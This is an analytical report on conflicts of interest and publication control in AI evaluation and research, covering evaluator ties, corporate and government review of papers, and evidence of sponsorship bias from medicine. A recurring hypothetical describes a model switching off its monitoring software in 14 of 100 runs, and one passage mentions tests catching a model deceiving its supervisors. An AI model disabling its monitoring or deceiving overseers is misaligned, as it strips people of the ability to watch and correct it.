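### Personal ties

The people who fund AI safety research, the people who do it and the people who build the models often know one another. In an earlier report, METR disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges credits METR for its candour but thinks the statement understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges suspects METR would have to as well under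 the same rule.

METR says that accurate and impartial assessment is its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. Disclosure is a weaker remedy than recusal, because a reader who learns that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic can't tell which sentences, if any, the friendship changed. But a conflict-of-interest rule as strict as the one accountants follow might leave nobody to do the work, because few people understand how companies train the most advanced models, and most of them learned it at one of those companies or alongside people who work there.

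People also move between AI companies, funders and standards organisations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and now heads Guidelight, an AI standards organisation. Longview was the second-largest donor in Manifund's count for 2025. Someone with that history has useful knowledge of all three kinds of organisation and also has former colleagues in each.

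The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that is meant to reveal such conflicts. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that it misses most of them. AEF-1 covers evaluators who work for the company during the evaluation, but not a job that ended last month, past consulting or a job offer for next month. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

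METR's assessment of Anthropic's acceleration is one of Bak-Coleman's examples. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question on simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was correct, and METR went further than the standard required by disclosing the talks in the same report. A stricter rule would have removed the evaluator from the project. Someone hoping for a job at Anthropic has a personal reason to be agreeable, whatever METR's own position, and the assessment required much judgement about evidence that readers couldn't see.

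Another example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his previous job. It's less clear which way this conflict would bias him. A former employee may be loyal to the company or may have left because of a disagreement, and in either case he knows what to examine there. Disclosing a recent job is useful even when its effect is unknown, because readers can weigh it for themselves.

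Donors can have their own ties to the companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, announced in May 2021, and Moskovitz and Schmidt took part. All three also fund AI safety research. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. Moskovitz has said he moved his Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle, which means he can't profit from it personally. The stake could still affect how much money he can give away, so grantees who want more money for the field have a slight interest in Anthropic's success.

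These ties don't always favour the company under study. Redwood Research, which depends on Coefficient Giving and therefore largely on Moskovitz's fortune, helped investigate OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor, although Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't bar the arrangement. He also acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If an investor's interests did influence Goodfire's work, the findings would probably be too harsh, which would be a greater risk to OpenAI than to the public.

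## When the employer approves the paper: company and government research teams

Unlike outside evaluators, a company's own researchers usually have no agreement that sets out what the company may do to their reports. The employer owns the data, pays their salaries and runs the approval process, which it can change at any time. Researchers who object can resign, but they have to leave the data behind.

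### From submission to sign-off

Approval procedures differ, but in a large company the researcher typically submits a draft with the name of the intended journal or conference, and a manager or colleague checks its quality. Specialists then look for patentable inventions, trade secrets and security problems. If the subject is sensitive, lawyers, communications staff and policy staff read the draft too, and a senior manager signs it off.

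Suppose a company's own staff, rather than an outside institute, found that the model switched off its monitoring software in 14 of 100 runs. They might receive these requests about their paper.

| Reviewer | Question | Possible request |
|---|---|---|
| Patent lawyer | Does the paper disclose an invention? | Wait until we have filed for a patent on the monitoring method. |
| Product team | Does it reveal a trade secret? | Remove the description of the training data. |
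| Security team | Could it help an attacker? | Remove the exact prompt. |
| Company lawyer | Could it get us into legal trouble? | Remove a customer's name, or remove the sentence that says we knew about the fault in March. |
| Communications and policy staff | How will journalists and regulators read it? | Write "in rare cases" instead of "in 14 of 100 runs". |

The patent lawyer, the product team and the security team would make the same requests even if the model had passed every run, because they are concerned with what the paper reveals. The communications staff object to the result itself because it makes the company look bad. Legal review can include both concerns, and the same lawyer can raise them in one email, since protecting a customer's privacy and protecting the company from a lawsuit both count as legal advice.

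Some companies also review projects before they start. This gives them more control than a veto over the paper, because if they reject a project, there are no findings to suppress.

### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020 Google began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before studying certain subjects, such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) drew on internal communications and interviews with researchers. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a longer extract of the same story, lists further subjects, including China, the oil industry, religion and bias in Google's own services. Eight current and former employees said the new review was in addition to the standard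 check for things like trade secrets.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told the researchers behind a study on content recommendation to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they needn't hide from the real challenges. The researchers then removed all references to Google's products, including a mention of YouTube in an earlier draft. These omissions matter more than the positive tone, because a study of recommendation systems is much less useful if it can't mention the one its authors' employer runs. Google declined to comment on the story.

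The story came out three weeks after Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, left the company in a dispute over a paper. The paper discussed the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they pick up from their training text. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and why they objected, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says it fired her.

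Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. A colleague, Nicolas Le Roux, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. Even if Dean's criticism was fair, the usual remedy for a thin literature review is to ask for more citations. The paper appeared in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it. By then Google had also fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving files out of the company, and had told staff it would revise its review procedures.

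### DeepMind's embargo

Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, had a reputation for publishing freely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of the newspaper's report, says that certain papers now had to wait six months and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

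The stated purpose of keeping an edge over competitors is ordinary. Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and rivals built businesses on it. But some of the papers DeepMind reportedly held back would have given competitors no new technique. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that they included work in which Google's own models performed poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

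Google's poor results are the clearer case, because a rival could find most of what they show by testing the model itself, while customers learn which model to avoid. The paper on OpenAI's weaknesses is harder to judge. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the laboratory doesn't block papers on security flaws and gives the affected company time to fix them first, which is normal practice in computer security. But a former employee remembered a worry that the paper would look like an attack on a competitor. DeepMind said that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

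Google has since reorganised the laboratory. In July 2026 the Financial Times found that most of the scientists who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had moved to other work within the past year (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* summarises the report). Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive soon afterwards. It's unclear what these changes mean for the embargo, but if more of the scientists now work on products, a larger share of their papers will be commercially sensitive and the same rule would hold them back.

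### Meta's lawyers and research on children

Meta's case concerns social media and virtual reality, not AI safety, but the company's internal review is far better documented than any AI laboratory's. In September 2025, six current and former researchers alleged that after Congress began scrutinising the company in 2021, its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research, as *Former Meta researchers* (2025) reported from the hearing.

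A week later, members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's "Social Issues Protocol", which required advance and additional review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Researchers could not ask teenagers anything that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. Meta's legal staff reportedly gave reasons including "regulatory concerns" and the wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using the platform. Under American privacy law, a service takes on extra duties, and the cost of meeting them, once it knows that a user is under 13.

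The most detailed account comes from Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he told senators that lawyers reviewed sensitive work at every stage. The lawyers called some studies "risky" because Meta would then know the results, ruled out analyses that might make its products look harmful, and decided who inside the company could read the reports. After Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research in 2021, he said, lawyers edited the results of nearly every report he produced.

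Meta denied that its lawyers edit results. It said that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being on its virtual reality platforms since 2022, and that privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. Sattizahn answered that the whistleblowers had run many of those studies themselves, under the restrictions they were complaining about. He also said that the deleted data came from an interview with a mother, who had consented, and that the researchers had recorded nothing that identified her child. The count of 180 studies does little to rebut the allegation, which concerns what Meta's lawyers did to the studies. The dispute over the deletion is harder to settle because the data are gone.

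A judge in Washington, D.C., has since read some of Meta's internal messages in the District's lawsuit against the company over harm to teenagers. Meta wanted to take back four documents, arguing that they contained confidential legal advice. The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits. In two of them, researchers relayed advice to remove findings about teenagers' developmental vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health.

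The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, issued in October 2025, notes that Meta did not dispute that these messages were accurate. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not keep them confidential because there was probable cause to believe that it had used its lawyers to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had done so. Meta disagreed, saying that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Even if this is true, Meta's lawyers could still have had studies blocked or redesigned.

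Other courts have sided with Meta on confidentiality. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the exception Williams had used didn't apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In June a magistrate judge protected an employee's exchanges with company lawyers who had urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of the deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). That seems a sensible compromise, because anyone who compares the versions can see what changed, even if the advice stays secret. In Washington, the appeals court refused in July to overturn the orders against Meta (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026).

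In August 2026 Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing. An outside auditor will get access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. But in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute points out that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. So parents would depend on officials to tell them if something is wrong.

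Bracy's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* reports that the settlement also creates an independent research foundation, to which Meta will give data from users who consent. Meta's lawyers will not control the writing of the foundation's papers, but teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who don't. More documents came out in October. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta wanted academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to poor mental health, and rebuffed its own employees' efforts to study that link.

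### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two people had left the team, including Tom Cunningham, who went to METR. In a farewell message he wrote that the team was caught between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* and eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarise the story.

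OpenAI replied that the team does rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company shouldn't avoid hard subjects but, as the leading developer, should also build solutions to the problems it raised. This is a reasonable ambition for a company but a bad rule for a research team if findings have to wait for solutions, because OpenAI may have no solution to offer people whose jobs disappear.

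The evidence here is weaker than in Meta's case. It consists mainly of a farewell message and unnamed sources, and nobody has produced an unpublished paper showing the lawyers' or lobbyists' edits. The earlier departure of Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for very advanced AI, supports the general picture. He left in October 2024 and gave the difficulty of publishing as one of his reasons. He said so many people now reviewed OpenAI's output, from so many angles, that he couldn't publish on all the topics he cared about. Brundage had helped write the company's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable in industry.

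Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its economists elsewhere in the company. Such a move can matter more than any change to the approval form. If economists answer to the people who present the company's case to governments, their manager has a reason to ask how a paper will look, even without a separate communications review.

### Government research

Government scientists face the same checks for secrets and security, plus a political one, because their superiors answer to politicians. In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency for technical standards. The teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, but NIST never published the report on the exercise, according to The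 Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

One participant confirmed in a post titled *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group had written a report that was never published. The participant added only that this was in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the White House, and left readers to draw their own conclusions. WIRED's unnamed sources said officials feared a clash with the incoming administration. One source said it had been hard to get papers out even under Joe Biden.

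Withholding 139 working attacks is defensible, but that doesn't explain why the whole report stayed unpublished. NIST could have removed the instructions for the attacks and still told readers which kinds of safeguard failed. The political motive is probable but unproven, because nobody has published an order to stop the report. Staff may not have needed an order if they guessed what the new administration would dislike.

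In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, and Gizmodo repeated it in *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre has still published some work. NIST lists an item from it on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and draft guidance for evaluators. If the centre kept reporting on Chinese models but not American ones, readers could no longer use its reports to compare the two, however careful each report was.

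The executive order called for voluntary government reviews of advanced models before release. In August the White House told a handful of technology companies that it would not publish the framework for these reviews. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people at the briefings, reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". The tests for hacking ability and the threshold at which a model is covered are classified. The framework itself isn't, but an official told The Next Web "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

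The administration can defend some of this secrecy. A company that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, and one that knew the threshold could stop just short of it. Neither worry applies to procedural details, such as who runs the review, how long it takes and what happens when a model fails. Companies that haven't seen the framework need to know this before they decide whether to volunteer. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some may not volunteer because they know too little, and that officials nevertheless planned a public event to promote the framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' warning that the companies that have seen it may get a head start.

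In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on its AI testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Withholding the framework differs from suppressing a study, because the framework contains rules, not findings. But it affects every later finding, because if the government announces that a model has passed, outsiders cannot say what it passed.

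Britain's AI Security Institute has published a little about its rules for releasing results. In a February 2024 statement of its approach to evaluations, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it would publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential to stop anyone gaming the tests. Three months later it published results for five leading models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple", so readers could see how safe the field was but couldn't tell which product to avoid. It did name the models in some reports later in 2024. A promise to publish "a selection" doesn't commit the institute to publishing any particular result. A stronger rule would specify who chooses the results, on what grounds, and the deadline for either publishing a result or explaining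 why not.

Australian researchers reviewed such rules across many public agencies and found that agencies give themselves rights ranging from making minor changes to suppressing results completely, according to Times Higher Education's *Funder review rights 'leave researchers in impossible position'* (2026). The review concerns outside academics who need an agency's data or staff, and whose position is therefore closer to METR's than to an employee's. Some agencies treat refusing to make requested changes as research misconduct, although making them can breach the national code on research conduct.

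One of the authors, Caitlin Brandenburg of Bond University, had experienced this herself. A state agency did not fund her study but controlled access to court staff and data. After more than six months, it sent back line-by-line edits that softened her results and replaced a quotation from an interview. They compromised on the text, but the agency forbade her to tell readers that it had reviewed and edited the manuscript. It also refused to discuss mediation while the university's integrity officers were in the room.

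Brandenburg says that review often works well and that the findings in her case were fairly uncontroversial. The authors accept edits that protect confidentiality, security or copyright. They want clear limits on other edits, reasonable deadlines, a way to settle disputes and a ban on suppressing results. They acknowledge that an agency could respond to such limits by refusing access altogether. The ban on disclosing the edits is the hardest part of the case to defend, because disclosing them would have revealed no secret other than the editing itself.

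### May an employer decide what it publishes?

The employer's argument is strong in ordinary cases. A company pays for research to improve its products, and no one expects a carmaker to publish every prototype test. If each internal study might end up in the news or in court, managers would also have a reason to commission fewer of them, and the public could lose safer products as well as the papers.

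In August 2026 a senior data analyst on Meta's side testified to a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research internal, because the Haugen leak had shown that such research would be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" by outsiders (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). Business groups also filed a brief against the Washington ruling. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Meta Platforms Inc v. District of Columbia* cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Lawyers routinely tell employees to write carefully, and a court would do harm if it treated all such advice as a cover-up.

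The risk of misinterpretation is a better reason to publish the full study than to withhold it. Outsiders read the leaked slides without their context partly because Meta had not published the research behind them. The employer's right to control publication covers only what is shared outside the company. It doesn't justify stopping a study to avoid learning the answer, or keeping the results from the executives who could fix the product, both of which Meta's lawyers did if Sattizahn's account is right.

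The argument weakens most when a company uses the research in public. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised governments it would publish for such models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including assurance evaluations, and that a report was forthcoming. There was still no report a week later, and Google published one in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. In August, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) covered a complaint from members of the British Parliament about the delay. OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the safety report on it.

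For those weeks Google asked customers to trust tests they couldn't read. A company can't fairly cite tests as evidence that its product is safe while keeping the results private. Meta did something similar when it answered its critics with the number of studies it had approved. Each company needed only to publish the studies it was relying on, with the dangerous details removed, or stop mentioning them.

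The same rule would apply to the researchers who found 14 failures in 100 runs. If their company has never said anything about its monitoring software, it has a fair case for repairing the fault quietly, at least while nobody outside is at risk. Once it tells customers that internal tests show the software works, it should publish the 14 failures. The case for quiet repair is also weaker if customers are already using the model, or if no outsider has the access needed to repeat the test and warn them. Staff who want to warn customers themselves have to rely on whistleblower law, which protects only some disclosures.

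A government agency has a weaker case than a company for withholding research, because the public paid for the work and a minister's embarrassment doesn't justify secrecy the way a trade secret can. Agencies do have better security reasons than most companies, and NIST might have been right to withhold the details of all 139 attacks. But it would still have had a duty to publish a report saying how many there were.

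## How much sponsorship changes what is published

The cases of Betty Dong and Meta show that sponsors sometimes hold research back, but not how often. To find out, researchers have compared sponsored studies with independent ones, checked what journals published against complete official records, and asked scientists what their funders did. Most of this work concerns medicine. The studies of AI and social media research are newer, and they mostly count ties to companies without testing whether those ties changed any findings.

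Sponsorship can mislead readers in several ways, and each takes different evidence to detect. The hypothetical institute that found a model switching off its monitoring software in 14 of 100 runs might never publish its report, or it might publish the correct figure but conclude that the model is ready for release. It might also never have run the test, because nobody paid for it. A count of unpublished reports could detect only the first of these problems.

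### Sponsored and independent drug trials

The broadest comparison is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, a nonprofit network that reviews medical evidence. The reviewers gathered 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with those funded in other ways, and pooled the figures where they could.

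| What the reviewers compared | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95 percent confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

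A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Harms are the medical outcome closest to an AI safety test, but the data on them come from only four papers, too few to show whether sponsorship raises or lowers the rate of favourable results. The data are compatible with sponsored studies reporting favourable results on harms much less often than independent ones, or almost three times as often.

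The sponsored studies assigned patients to treatments about as carefully as the independent ones and were better at keeping people from knowing who was getting which treatment. A reader who checked the methods in the usual way would therefore not have noticed the bias.

Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, but a correlation can't establish that. A company might mainly test drugs it has good reason to expect to work, and its results would then be better even if it never interfered with a paper. It might also compare its drug with a weak competitor, which makes a favourable result more likely before there is anything to publish. The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials with only industry money and 80 percent of those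 with mixed funding. This difference doesn't establish causation either, because companies may share the cost mainly when they are less sure of a product.

Research on AI coding tools shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of funding. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a review of this research, calls GitHub's studies of its own Copilot tool rigorous but flags that GitHub paid for them, and relies on independent work where it can. In GitHub's best-known experiment, programmers who used Copilot finished a task about 56 percent faster. METR found in 2025 that AI tools made experienced developers 19 percent slower. The two studies had different funding, but they also used different tools and tasks. The programmers in GitHub's experiment wrote a small web server from scratch, while METR's developers worked on large projects they already knew well. The difference in tools or tasks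 could explain the gap without any bias by GitHub.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids much of this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. Different funders have often tested the same pair of antidepressants or antipsychotics, so the main difference between those trials is who paid. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding.

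Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49 percent more effective relative to the other treatments in the trial when its manufacturer was involved. Oostrom also confirmed both suspicions about the simpler comparisons, finding that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to test them against.

The trials' dosage, length and mix of patients explained almost none of the 49 percent, although Oostrom couldn't observe some differences, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients. Unpublished trials explained much more. Oostrom had results for only 23 percent of the 163 comparable antidepressant trials that researchers registered between 2006 and 2010. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones Oostrom found, including them would shrink the sponsor's advantage by about half on one set of assumptions and 90 percent on another. These estimates have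 large margins of error, but they make missing results the most important cause anyone has identified.

The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other rules and habits changed around the same time, so registration may not be the only cause.

### Unfavourable results that never appear

To get a drug approved in the United States, a company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. This let researchers compare the 74 trials of 12 antidepressants approved from 1987 onwards with what journals published. According to NEJM Clinician, the FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, only 14 appeared, and 11 of those articles made the result look positive.

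A doctor who read all the articles would have seen 48 apparently positive trials out of 51, or 94 percent, while the FDA judged 51 percent of all the trials positive, including the unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials would have raised the positive share from 51 to 73 percent even if the journals had described every published trial as the FDA did. Misleading write-ups raised it further, to 94 percent.

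*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published. Of the 15 negative ones, seven were published as negative and six weren't published at all. The other two appeared only in a joint article, whose positive result came from a different way of handling patients who dropped out. Even so, the share of negative trials reported openly rose from 11 to 47 percent.

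The average hides large differences between drugs. All four negative trials of vortioxetine were published as negative, but none of the five negative trials of vilazodone was published. Doctors could therefore read only about vilazodone's two successful trials, while the FDA knew of all seven.

Oostrom found that independent trials with weak results still had a good chance of publication. Journals were evidently willing to print such results, which makes it more likely that many sponsors didn't submit theirs. Some trials may still be missing because journals prefer positive results.

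A short calculation shows how much blocking can distort a field. Let p be the share of all results that are favourable, and s the share of unfavourable results that sponsors block. If every favourable result appears, the favourable share of the published results is:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers run 100 tests, of which 60 produce results favourable to the sponsor and 40 produce unfavourable ones. If sponsors block half of the unfavourable results, readers see 60 favourable results and 20 unfavourable ones, so 75 percent of what they see is favourable. If sponsors block 90 percent of the unfavourable results, that share rises to about 94 percent.

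Readers can't tell from the 75 percent figure how many results sponsors blocked. The figure would be the same if sponsors blocked nothing and 75 percent of all results were favourable, or if only half were favourable and sponsors blocked two-thirds of the rest. For antidepressants, researchers can find out by comparing published trials with the FDA's files. AI research has no equivalent, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of the safety tests they have run or paid for.

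*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) claims that most findings about technology's harms remain hidden as trade secrets. The court documents about Meta make this plausible for one company, but no outsider could have made the count needed to support "most".

A count of unpublished AI results would also overstate how many results sponsors had blocked. AI researchers seldom publish negative results, according to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, and funders' preferences are only one reason. Reviewers reject such papers, writing them up takes time, and few people cite them. In safety research, the preference for positive results may even work against the sponsor. A test that catches a model deceiving its supervisors is bad news for the company but makes a more exciting paper than a test that finds nothing. Researchers might therefore tend to publish too many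 alarming results, even as companies try to suppress such results.

### What readers can infer when a company leaves an assessment

A company can also keep a bad result from the public by withdrawing from an assessment before publication. How much readers can infer from the withdrawal depends on whether they know the company took part and on how often companies withdraw for other reasons.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 companies begin an assessment and 20 of them get a bad result. Half of those 20 leave before publication, but only 10 percent of the other 80 do. Ten companies with bad results and eight without have then left, so about 56 percent of those that left had a bad result. A reader who knows nothing else about a company should therefore raise the estimated chance that it had a bad result from 20 percent to about 56 percent on learning that it left.

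A company's exit is evidence of a bad result but far from proof, since eight of the 18 companies that left had good results and may have run out of staff time. If half the companies with good results also left, the chance that a company that left had a bad result would stay at 20 percent. The exits also make the rest of the industry look safer, because only 10 of the 82 remaining companies, or 12 percent, have a bad result.

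Readers can draw these conclusions only if they know which companies began an assessment. METR offered companies a silent exit from its Frontier Risk Report, so readers wouldn't know if a company had begun and then left. Because a silent exit attracts no suspicion, more companies with bad results may choose to leave.

### Favourable conclusions from ordinary results

A sponsor doesn't have to hide a result if the paper's conclusion makes the result sound better than it is. By Cochrane's estimate, if conclusions agreed with results in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. That estimate rests on only six papers.

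*Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, cites a larger effect. The odds that a trial recommended the experimental drug as the drug of choice were 5.3 times as high if a for-profit organisation had paid for the trial, even after adjusting for how well the drug had worked. If 20 of 100 trials with other funding recommended the drug, about 57 of 100 for-profit trials with similar results would recommend it, which is a big difference but less than 5.3 times as many.

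Animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, show that results and conclusions can even point in opposite directions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that studies without industry money reported larger benefits. Yet 18 of the 19 studies with industry money reached a favourable conclusion, compared with 21 of the 28 without it, though this difference could be due to chance. Academics have their own reasons to want impressive results, which may help explain the larger benefits in the independent studies.

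Reviews of passive smoking offer a cleaner test of sponsorship's effect, because all the reviewers could read the same studies. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Unpublished data can't easily explain a gap that large. The industry may have changed some of these authors' minds or sought out people who already agreed with it.

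Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for AI safety, though there are individual examples. In August 2026, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research, but the private version of the same report expressed less certainty. To measure how common this is, researchers would need many pairs of conclusions drawn from the same evidence by people with different funders.

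### What researchers report about their funders

Surveys can detect pressure that leaves no trace in a published paper. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers from 208 trials of health programmes on diet, exercise, sexual health, and tobacco, alcohol and drug use. The survey asked whether the funder had done any of seven things, from delaying publication until after an election to discrediting members of the team.

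Researchers from 104 trials responded. Of the 98 who answered these questions, 18 (18 percent) reported at least one such event. The most common, which nine people reported, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable. Six said the funder had asked them to alter their conclusions, and three said it had asked them to leave out findings.

Half of the authors didn't respond, so the true share could be anywhere from 9 percent, if none of them had experienced any pressure, to 59 percent, if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think 18 percent is too low, partly because they found the authors through published trials and so missed any trial that a funder had kept from being published. This is a good point, but people with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond, which would make the figure too high. And because all the trials were published, the survey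 measures how often funders applied pressure, not how often it worked.

None of the reports of pressure came from trials with only industry or philanthropic funding. The highest rate, 28 percent, was for government agencies whose main business isn't research, such as local councils and ministries. The sample was too small to compare types of funder with confidence, so this doesn't show that companies interfere less, but it does suggest that public money doesn't guarantee freedom to publish. An agency that runs a health programme has an interest in hearing that the programme works. McCrabb and colleagues also cite a British inquiry led by Stephen Sedley, a retired judge, who found that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed key findings on minimum alcohol prices, so Parliament made its decision without them.

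### Questions nobody pays to answer

The tobacco industry influenced what scientists studied as well as how they described their results. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies jointly funded research into possible causes of disease other than smoking, such as genes and viruses. Much of it was competent science, and the scientists could publish it freely. But it directed money and attention away from whether smoking caused disease, the question that threatened the companies.

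Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compare this history with the way large technology companies fund universities. They argue that the funding improves a company's image, influences what universities do and which questions scientists study, and helps the company find sympathetic academics. The comparison shows how a company could steer research without censoring any of it. It doesn't show that technology companies have the same intentions, or how large the effect is.

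In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much sponsorship changes what is published. They took 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. They counted a tie if an author had worked for one of these companies, taken its money or collaborated with its staff within the three to five years for which the journal requires disclosure.

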